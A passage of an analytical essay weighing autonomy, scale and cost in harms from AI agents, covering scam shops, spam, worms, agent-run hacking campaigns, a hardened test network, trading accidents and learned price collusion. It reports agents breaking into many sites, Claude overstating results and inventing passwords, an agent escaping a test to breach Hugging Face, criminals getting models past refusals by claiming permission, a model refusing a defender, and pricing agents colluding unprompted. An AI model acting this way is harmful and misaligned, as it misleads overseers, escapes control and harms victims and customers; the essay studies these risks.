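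Autonomy explains this harm much better than scale and low cost do. A single agent making one purchase at human speed can lose its owner's money. If the agent needed approval before buying, the owner might notice that the shop looks wrong. But criminals designed these scams for people, so how much approval would help depends on how often the owner would have fallen for the same site.

Squire's experiment shows one way an agent's defences can fail. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. In one conversation, the seller, played by Meta's Muse, broke character and warned the buyer not to send money before receiving the furniture. The buyer, also played by Muse, dismissed the warning as an injection and paid. Muse buyers reasoned this way about warnings in 35 conversations.

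Scale makes the problem worse through correlated failure, in which many copies of an agent make the same mistake because they share a model. People who visit a fake shop differ in what makes them suspicious. But if a million shoppers use the same agent, a criminal can test a site privately against one copy, adjust it until the copy pays, and expect it to work on many of the others. The criminal therefore has more to gain from finding a flaw in a popular agent than from exploiting one person's bad judgement, which loses only that person's money.

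By Herley's condition, AI agents could be far more attractive victims than people. Perhaps one person in 10,000 falls for a Nigerian scam, so the scammer profits only if a success brings in more than about 10,000 times the cost of an attempt. If 11% of the agents that reach a fake shop pay, a success needs to bring in only more than about nine times the cost of an attempt. People's limited attention also restricts fraud against them. Agents could remove that limit, since an agent looking for the cheapest patio set may read every offer it finds.

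### What reduced spam

Spam is now a minor nuisance for most people because countermeasures reduced the number of messages that got through or made it harder to send them in bulk. The programs that send spam did not become safer, and nobody required a person to approve each message.

Filters blocked much of Storm's spam. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of its pharmacy messages, and many of those never reached an inbox. *Spamalytics* reports that when test accounts were added to Storm's lists, Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none. Filtering does involve judgement, but only about the message, and it doesn't change the sender's program. The spammer's scale also makes filtering easier, because a message sent to millions of people gives a filter millions of chances to recognise it.

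Spammers could also forge sender addresses for almost nothing until sender authentication was introduced. The owner of an internet domain can now publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail and attach a digital signature to each message, so a receiving server can check whether an email that appears to come from a bank really does. Spammers can still buy their own domains, but a new domain has no reputation and soon acquires a bad one, so they have to keep replacing them. Heiding and colleagues' figure of one cent per email is the cost of these replacements.

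The clearest natural experiment came in November 2008, when two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company. Criminals had been using its servers to control several of the largest botnets. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost at once. The infected computers still had the same software and the same autonomy, but they no longer received orders. Spam recovered over the following months as criminals moved to other hosts. The episode shows that the harm closely followed the volume of spam and that a cut in volume doesn't last if sending remains cheap.

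Some of these remedies will not work against AI-written fraud. When every email is different, a filter can't rely on having seen the message before. Models may be able to judge the content instead. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is a very small sample, and a filter that wrongly blocked one good email in ten would still flag none of them about 15% of the time. Czybik and colleagues suggest making it harder to connect email addresses with personal information, which would deprive the attacker's model of the details it uses.

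Conversations are harder to filter than emails. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used safety filters, which caught none of them, because a friendly question about somebody's day is harmless on its own. A bank can still block a payment to a suspicious account without reading the messages that led to it.

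## Cyberattacks

Unlike fraud, which depends on someone believing a message, a cyberattack can succeed without persuading anyone. Programs have broken into computers without human help for decades, and the fastest were self-copying worms, which involve almost no decision-making.

### Slammer and WannaCry

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. Growth then slowed because the worm's traffic clogged the internet. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and researchers who measured its spread found that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

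Slammer did its damage through the traffic it generated, since it contained no instructions to steal or delete anything. Cash machines stopped working, airlines cancelled flights, and emergency dispatchers near Seattle had to work on paper. Early estimates of the cost were around $1 billion.

WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, locked people's files and demanded a ransom of $300 or more. It infected over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The National Health Service in England cancelled around 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. As with spam, the victims lost far more than the criminals gained. Estimates of worldwide losses went as high as $4 billion, while the attackers collected only about $140,000 in the first few months.

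A person who broke into one computer an hour would need 36 years of full-time work to match the 75,000 that Slammer infected, and most owners would have repaired their machines long before then. So the harm depended on scale rather than on any decisions the worms made. Both worms ran unsupervised, but they could hardly have worked otherwise, since nobody can approve each infection when the number doubles every 8.5 seconds.

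The worms made no decisions, which was also a weakness. Every copy tried the same thing, so a computer that resisted one copy resisted them all. Six months before the Slammer outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited, and it had patched WannaCry's two months before that outbreak. WannaCry also checked for a particular web address before spreading and stopped if the address existed, where a human attacker would have tried something else. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the first day, which halted most of the spread.

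### How much of the work people still do

An AI agent can also try a different approach, and criminals and spies have begun to use agents for this reason. The published cases differ greatly in how much of the work people still did.

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates, from the pace and volume of requests, that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the first break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take.

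These approvals took little time. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents searched a database for two to six hours and a person worked for five to twenty minutes. But the operators also had to check results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude's unreliable judgement also limited the scale of the campaign, because each false result took up some of the operators' time.

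In May 2026, another Chinese-speaking attacker attacked over 460 targets, some with an agent based on the DeepSeek model and some by hand with conventional scripts, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions to the agent after its initial task. The agent gave up on one product when it looked unpromising, researched ten others and chose a more popular one. It found three systems running vulnerable versions, but ordinary settings such as a required login kept it out of all three. The manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

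This is nearly a controlled comparison because one attacker used two levels of autonomy in the same period. The attacks with less autonomy did more harm, but the two methods went after different products, so the agent may have picked harder targets. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed by a narrow margin. The agent also harmed its own user by making the attacker's whole working directory public when asked to share some files, which is how Unit 42 found out about the campaign.

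Agents were more successful in the second half of the year. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, mentions two campaigns that the Israeli firm Gambit Security uncovered. Extortionists broke into seven organisations with the help of an AI programming tool, and a separate group used agents to break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records.

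The largest known case involves Cairn, a free program that coordinates several agents working on one problem. A user gives it a starting point and a goal, and the agents post their findings on a shared board. Cairn's author says it was not designed for hacking. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found more than 20 Cairn control panels that criminals had left open to anyone on the internet. According to *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), 14 of the panels probably belonged to one Chinese-speaking group, which was trying to get lasting access to online shops and their payment systems.

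The group's campaign began on 25 September. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100, including those of the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and Fagerland estimated the total computing cost at roughly $5,000. People could add hints to the shared board, but Snorre found that the group had largely automated even giving the agents new targets.

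| Campaign | What people did | Targets | Successes | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Chose targets, approved key steps, checked results | About 30 | A handful | Not published |
| DeepSeek agent, May 2026 | Set the initial task | Part of over 460 | None | Not published |
| Same attacker, by hand | Chose methods and ran scripts | Part of over 460 | 3 thefts of data, 11 systems controlled | None for AI |
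| Cairn, September and October 2026 | Wrote brief instructions, automated the supply of targets | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | About $5,000 |

The table can't establish a trend because the attackers and targets differ too much from row to row. Three of the four rows also describe criminals who accidentally left their own systems open, and more careful criminals may work differently.

A break-in also does not necessarily cause a loss. Reuters could not determine how much data the Cairn agents took. Deere found no sign that they had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that its breached site held only product support pages. The damage is clearer in an attack on the programming service OpenCode the same month. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that it affected 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as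 much as $1,700.

### The price of an hour's supervision

The Cairn campaign cost about $4.17 per site, or $50 for each successful break-in. This low price depended on leaving the agents alone. The supervision formula adds the cost of human time to the cost of computing. If a person paid $50 an hour had spent one hour on each of the 1,200 sites, the campaign would have cost another $60,000, raising the cost of each break-in to about $650. The work would also have kept ten people busy full-time for the three weeks the campaign lasted.

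| Human time per site | Total cost | Cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $50 |
| Ten minutes | $15,000 | $150 |
| One hour | $65,000 | $650 |

The middle row uses the upper end of the human time in Anthropic's first example. Even that small amount of supervision would have tripled the cost.

Under Herley's condition, an hour of supervision would have stopped the campaign only if the average break-in was worth less than the $650 it would then have cost. If an average site were worth $200 to the group, the unsupervised campaign would earn $15,000 and the closely supervised one would lose $45,000. A shop with thousands of stored card numbers is probably worth much more than $650, and a page of vacuum cleaner manuals much less, so supervision would probably have led the group to attack fewer and richer sites. A skilled supervisor might also have helped the agents succeed more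 often, but even with twice as many break-ins, each would have cost $325.

A defender of the autonomy explanation would point out that the low cost came from the agents' independence. The two thought experiments that hold autonomy fixed help show how much each factor contributed. In the first, only one copy of the agent runs. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, that copy could try about 22 sites and get into about two by running day and night for three weeks, so nearly all the harm would disappear.

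In the second scenario, thousands of copies run but a person makes every decision in advance, so the group would have needed an ordinary scanning program that tries a fixed list of known weaknesses on every site. The manual attacks that Unit 42 describes suggest that such a program would have got into some of the sites. But it would have missed others. In one case that impressed Fagerland, the agents found nothing wrong with a large company's main application and then worked for hours until they discovered another way in. It is unknown how many of the hundred break-ins needed this kind of persistence, and therefore how many a fixed program could have achieved.

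### Many attempts against many defences

A simple model shows why trying something different matters so much. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers an organisation with several layers of protection, such as passwords, firewalls and alarms for unusual activity. An attacker has to get past all of them in the same attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

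> L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that one defence fails, n is the number of defences, and N is the number of independent attempts. Attempts are independent if they differ enough that one can succeed where another failed.

If each of ten defences fails 43% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.43¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. This is pⁿ in the formula. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − pⁿ, and the chance that N attempts in a row all fail is (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

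| Independent attempts | 10 defences | 15 defences | 25 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.002% | Under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 96% | 0.07% |

A few extra defences can undo most of the effect of scale. Going from 5 attempts to 1,000 raises the chance of a break-in from 0.1% to about 19%, but adding five more defences, each as weak as the others, lowers it to about 0.3%. Each new defence offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attempts, and five together offset a 68-fold increase. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for very large increases in the number of attackers.

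A thousand identical attempts count as one. If a computer's defences hold against one copy of a worm, they hold against the next 999, so N stays at 1 however many copies arrive. The model therefore fills in the four-cell grid for this kind of attack, using ten defences:

| | One attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same method every time** | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| **Different method every time** | 0.02% | 19% |

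An attacker gains nothing from running more copies without varying the method, or from varied methods without making more than one attempt. Together they raise the chance of success about 900-fold, and because each depends on the other, we can't divide that increase between them.

A worm avoids this problem by attacking many machines rather than the same one repeatedly. Some of them will be unpatched, so a million copies that each attack a different computer can do great damage with a single method. Identical copies are enough for an attacker who doesn't care which computers they reach, but breaking into one well-defended company requires a variety of methods.

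Attacks can vary even when the software doesn't choose its means. A programmer could write a thousand different attacks in advance, and a script could then try them in a fixed order. Writing them used to take so much skilled labour that few attackers would do it for an ordinary target. An agent can produce the variety itself, which cost a few dollars per site in the Cairn campaign.

### Attackers that learn

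So far the model assumes that an attacker starts again from nothing after each failure. Lohn also considers attackers that learn. Once they have beaten a defence, it stays beaten, and they can concentrate on the next one. On average, the number of failed tries they need is

> n(1 − p)/p

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, this comes to about 13. Without learning, the attacker would need about 4,600 attempts on average.

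Adding defences helps much less against an attacker that learns. Each defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker that doesn't learn has to make, but only adds to the number for one that does. Going from ten defences to fifteen raises the average number of attempts from 4,600 to about 315,000 for the attacker that doesn't learn, and raises the number of failed attempts from 13 to 20 for the one that does.

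Choosing methods well can matter more than the number of attempts, which limits how much scale can explain. An attacker that can learn from a couple of dozen tries is likely to get further than a thousand attackers that each make one independent attempt. The espionage campaign had about 30 targets, far fewer than a spam campaign would have, and its agents carried what they had learned about each target from one session to the next over several days.

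Supporters of the scale explanation can reasonably reply that human hackers have always learned from failure. An attacker who learns may now cost $50 per success, while a skilled person would cost hundreds of dollars a day. On this view, agents have made an old and dangerous type of attacker cheap enough to use on ordinary companies. I think this is right about what is new, but supporters who argue this way also concede that the damage comes from the attacker's ability to learn, and that the low price only spreads it to more targets.

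An attacker who learns from failed attempts risks being noticed on each one. If the defenders detect 5% of attempts, the attacker in this example has about a 50% chance of getting through 13 failures unseen. If they detect 20%, the chance falls to about 5%. Detection therefore works best when each defence is also hard enough to require many attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, an organisation detects 5% of attempts and has 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to beat. The chance that at least one of 100,000 learning attackers gets in is then less than 5%. Doubling the number of defences, their difficulty or the detection rate reduces that chance to roughly one in a hundred million.

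Real defences are less independent than the models assume. One stolen administrator's password may get an attacker through several of them, so fifteen layers may protect a company no better than a few independent ones would. Lohn presents the models as simplifications meant to help people think about scale. They are more useful for comparing kinds of attacker than for estimating any real company's risk.

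### A hardened test network

The experts Forlini interviewed gave different reasons for the growth in agent attacks. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, emphasised that agents work around the clock for a fraction of what human attackers cost. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that models had become much better at analysing code and could act more autonomously. Her first point concerns capability rather than autonomy or scale.

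The best evidence on autonomy comes from a test in late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from a commercial security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had no deliberately planted one. Each model received only a goal and worked without human help.

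AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
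| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

This is close to the comparison the grid requires, except that capability varies while autonomy and scale stay the same. All three models ran unsupervised, chose their own means and pursued a goal that people had set. One successful run was enough to take over the network, so the takeover did not depend on running many copies. Lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Sol would only have made its failed runs cheaper. Greater capability also lowered the cost, since the stronger of the two Astra models succeeded for less than half the price of the other.

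Supervision adds proportionally much less to the cost of an attack like this. An hour of a person's time would raise the median cost by 30%, from $168 to $218, whereas it makes each attempt in the Cairn campaign 13 times as expensive. A rule or technical measure that forced attackers to supervise their agents would therefore protect small websites more than valuable networks.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the test's important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real networks have staff who might notice a 15-hour attack, but they also have careless users and forgotten old systems, which the simulation lacked. AISI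 thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

An AI agent's hacking ability depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. The American contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. According to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026), the other models caught up once they had cheap additional software around them. Withholding the strongest model may therefore gain defenders less time than a ranking of models would suggest.

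The attacker's skill also matters. Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied records of conversations with AI models that criminals had left on their computers. Novices built tools that worked, but poorly, and could not improve them. Experts built what Talos calls astonishing capabilities. This suggests that AI still multiplies human skill more than it replaces it, although the Cairn campaign, with its hundred-character instructions, is evidence that some attacks no longer need much skill.

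### Cheap labour for defenders

Defenders can use the same cheap agents. Anthropic argues at the end of its report on the espionage campaign that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the case. Talos likewise urges companies to have agents sort through security alerts so that people can look at the few that matter. If agents help both sides equally, they might increase the number of attacks without increasing the number of successful ones.

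Lohn's model gives one way to test the argument. If AI makes labour a hundred times cheaper for everybody, an attacker who could afford five independent attempts can now afford 500. To keep the chance of a break-in at 0.1%, the defender has to go from ten defences to about sixteen. Defences need to increase far less than attempts do, so an equal fall in labour costs favours the defender.

But defenders also face a problem that attackers don't, and that cheap agent labour doesn't solve. Lohn notes that each extra defence may slow down work or annoy the people who have to use it.

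The result also depends on speed. In a second version of the model, the defences don't have to hold. They only have to delay the intruder until somebody notices. The chance that one attack gets past all n of them in time is

> e^(−λτn)

where λ is the rate at which defenders detect an intruder and τ is the time it takes to get past one defence. If λτ equals 1 and there are ten defences, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. When both sides become ten times faster, λ rises tenfold, τ falls tenfold and the chance for each attack stays the same, although the attacker has time for more attacks. When only the attacker becomes faster, the balance changes dramatically. Doubling the attacker's speed alone raises the chance to about 1 in 150, which helps as much as making about 150 times as many attempts.

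Relative speed is therefore the aspect of scale that should worry defenders most, but they can slow activity on their own systems. Lohn's examples are requiring a person's approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave and locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers also often choose to work slowly, because fast activity sets off alarms. An agent that can act thousands of times a minute may have to give up much of that speed to stay hidden.

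The real cases give the argument some support. By mid-October, the Cairn campaign had not breached about 11 in 12 of the sites it targeted, and ordinary settings stopped the agent in Unit 42's case. Imperfect defenses can also help. At $4.17 per site, reducing the group's success rate from 1 in 12 to 1 in 120 would raise the cost of a break-in from $50 to $500, which might make attacks on many small shops unprofitable.

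The support is weaker for society as a whole than for a single organisation. Suppose 100,000 companies each have 15 of the defences in Lohn's example and each face 1,000 independent attempts. Any one company has only a 0.3% chance of a break-in, but attackers would still get into more than 300 of them, so criminals who don't care which company they rob can still do well.

Defenders may also have trouble getting help from AI models. In July 2026, an agent that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The company asked a commercial model to help it respond, but the model refused because of its safety rules. Forlini reports that Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Attackers seem to have less difficulty. Talos found that most of the criminals in its records got models to comply by saying they had permission.

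Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that downloadable models could lead to widespread and devastating attacks, while others think they help defenders more. The Hugging Face case supports the second view, but it is only one case, and it would be weaker evidence for this if commercial models became better at recognising genuine victims.

Cheap labour's greatest advantage for defenders is that one repair can protect everyone. If an agent finds a flaw in a browser before criminals do, the maker can fix it for hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas a criminal has to exploit victims separately. The Singapore Consensus reports a sharp rise in discoveries of flaws, so the benefit could be large.

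But a patch protects only the people who install it, and many victims of Slammer and WannaCry had had months to do so. They would have much less time now, because a model can work out from the patch how to exploit the flaw, as in the Firefox test that Epoch AI reported. A large bank can pay staff to install patches within hours, but a small online shop may have nobody whose job it is. An agent could do it cheaply, but the owner would have to give it control over the shop's systems and trust it not to break anything.

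## Automated trading

Financial markets are a good place to apply the test because regulators can use exchange records to reconstruct what trading programs did, often to the second. Two of the worst accidents involved programs that followed fixed rules at very high speed. But in simulations, as few as two programs that learn their own strategies have kept prices high without instructions to do so.

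### What a trading program does

A pension fund that tried to sell a million shares in a single order would push the price down before it had sold most of them. Its broker therefore uses a program that splits the order into many small ones and sends them out over minutes or hours. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, explains that the investor chooses the program with a few clicks on a drop-down menu. According to Gensler (2010), who chaired the CFTC at the time, the investor can set the time period, the order's share of total trading and how much of the order other traders can see. The investor then clicks "OK", and the program often runs without further human help.

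High-frequency traders use programs to buy and sell for their own firms. They make a very large number of trades and rarely hold a big position for long.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes traditional trading programs as rigid rules that people define and code. Fixed rules suit this work because a simple rule can react in a tiny fraction of a second, the firm can test it beforehand, and a client who has decided to sell doesn't want the program to reconsider. Such programs run unsupervised, but they can't choose their goals and have little choice in how to pursue them.

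### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. A joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the crash to one large sale of E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The market was already fragile. According to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk by 2:30 p.m. to 45% of their level earlier in the day.

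| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them, and the price falls 5.1% |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In the wider market, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
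| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then begins to rise |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The selling program's only rule was to aim for sales equal to 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". On the three days before the crash, about 5,900 contracts traded per minute, according to figures in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to finish. But the crash made trading far heavier, so the program sold faster, reaching about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause.

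Kirilenko and colleagues also examined the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts. These traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, and together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Just before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

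A slower version of the program would probably have done much less harm. The high-frequency traders and the slower professional middlemen together held at most 6,000 contracts. Selling 2,600 contracts a minute, the program could fill that capacity in under two and a half minutes. At 530 a minute, it would have taken over eleven minutes, giving other buyers more time to arrive.

The joint report also describes an earlier sale by the same fund manager. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, and no crash followed. But staff had also entered some of the orders by hand, the programs had taken price and time into account, and the market was under less stress. The comparison therefore can't show whether the slower pace or the better judgement kept prices stable.

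FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the seller, Waddell & Reed, replied that the market normally absorbs sales of this size easily. Its order was only about 1.5% of the contracts traded that day. Kirilenko and colleagues also mention research suggesting that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, so the sale may not explain the whole crash.

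The program's weakness was that it decided too little, although a defender of the autonomy explanation can point out that it kept selling with no human step in between. A person watching the price would probably have stopped. The SEC Historical Society notes the joint report's warning that a large automated sale is especially dangerous when the program ignores prices. Some freedom to respond to the falling price, which is a choice of means, would probably have made this program safer.

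### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened.

The program split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers.

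At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned the error. They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, 212 customer orders reached the old function. It had no working counter, so it kept sending smaller orders for each customer order long after that order had been filled.

Senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't tell where the shares came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the program had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

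The program made about 1,480 trades a second and lost about $115 on each. At the same loss per trade, a slower version would have lost much less in the same 45 minutes.

| Trades per second | Trades in 45 minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,480 (actual speed) | 4 million | $460 million |
| 10 | 27,000 | $3.1 million |
| 1 | 2,700 | $310,000 |

The figures for the slower versions would probably be lower still, because Knight's own orders pushed prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Staff might have taken longer to notice a slow fault, though. A fault that made one trade a second for a whole trading day would have lost about $2.7 million. The SEC writes that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

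Knight also lacked an automatic check. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. A working limit would have halted the program almost at once, even at full speed. Because the program traded so fast, the error was expensive and only another program could have stopped it in time.

Both accidents are good evidence that a program can do great harm without choosing its means or ends, but they support only part of the claim about scale. Each began with one firm's program, so the harm came from speed rather than a low price or thousands of copies. Access also mattered, since few companies could send millions of orders straight to the exchanges.

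### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Other programs work out their own strategies by trial and error. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), economists have worried since about 2015 that such programs might learn to collude. Strictly speaking, competitors collude when they keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts the others.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with two simulated firms that sold competing products. In each round, both firms' programs set their prices at the same moment. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from experience. Each one kept a table with a score for every price it could charge, given the prices in recent rounds. It usually charged the price with the highest score but sometimes tried another at random. After each round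 it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

> new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

Here α is the learning rate, or the weight the program gives the latest round, and δ is the weight it gives future profit compared with profit now.

Suppose two firms both charge a high price, each earns $10 a round, and δ is 0.9. Keeping the price high then has a score of 100, because 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $18 this round. If the rival does not respond, undercutting has a higher score, 18 + 0.9 × 100 = 108. But if the rival starts a price war that lowers the next round's best score to 80, undercutting has a score of 18 + 0.9 × 80 = 90. With a learning rate of 0.1, a program that began with a score of 108 for undercutting would have to trigger such a price war six times before that score fell below 100.

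Calvano and colleagues ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times. The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody instructed the programs to collude. They couldn't communicate, and they started with no information about the market. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

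Dou and colleagues found something similar in a simulated financial market. Several traders know what an asset is really worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons. An informed trader who trades aggressively moves the price, which reveals what the trader knows to everyone. The informed traders would earn more if they all held back, but each is tempted to trade more than the others.

The researchers gave these traders Q-learning programs, which learned to hold back in two ways. In markets with little random trading and prices that were slow to reflect an asset's value, the programs learned to punish suspiciously large price moves by all trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. Punishment doesn't work in noisier or more efficient markets, but there the programs became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. Bold trading has more variable results, so a program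 that suffered one large unlucky loss might drop the bold strategy and never find out that it was good on average. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, at the expense of other investors.

The two thought experiments give the opposite result for collusion from the one they gave for Knight. Collusion needs only two programs, each setting one price per round, and once they have learned to collude they could change prices once a day and still overcharge customers. If people wrote every pricing rule in advance, collusion that nobody intended would disappear. A manager could still write a rule that punished price cuts, but then a person would have chosen to collude. The harm therefore depends on the programs choosing their means but not their ends, since the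 owners set the goal of making a profit. Greater numbers can even reduce this harm, because adding competitors weakens collusion.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in the stations' pricing, and couldn't see what the programs had learned.

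### How long the learning takes

The main practical objection is that Q-learning is extremely slow. Calvano and colleagues report that their programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take about 820 years, and no market stays the same for that long. In the slides *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) likewise notes that the work of Dou and colleagues describes behaviour after learning has stabilised.

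At one round a second, the same learning would take three and a half days. So speed can determine whether this harm happens in practice, even though the harm comes from what the programs choose. Calvano and colleagues add that prices began to rise long before the programs finished learning. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, although the program would still have to adapt to real competitors.

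In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This hardly matters to customers, because an unintended high price costs them as much as an intended one. But the word does matter for "artificial stupidity", in which no program punishes another. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms would probably soon drop programs that kept prices high only because they had failed to find a better strategy. Dou and colleagues reply that no trader would want to upgrade, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This reply is weak, since a trader might upgrade anyway for a few very profitable months before the others caught up.

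The objection about time largely doesn't apply to language models, because their training covers a great deal about business before they set their first price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents based on language models reached high prices without instructions to collude. Each run lasted 300 rounds, or about ten months at one price a day.

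In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), agents acted as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers both make offers. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Some models were more likely to collude than others, and instructions about urgency or oversight changed what they did.

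High prices in such markets aren't always a sign of collusion, since some of the agents may be poor traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model traders approached the competitive price less reliably than markets of people did.

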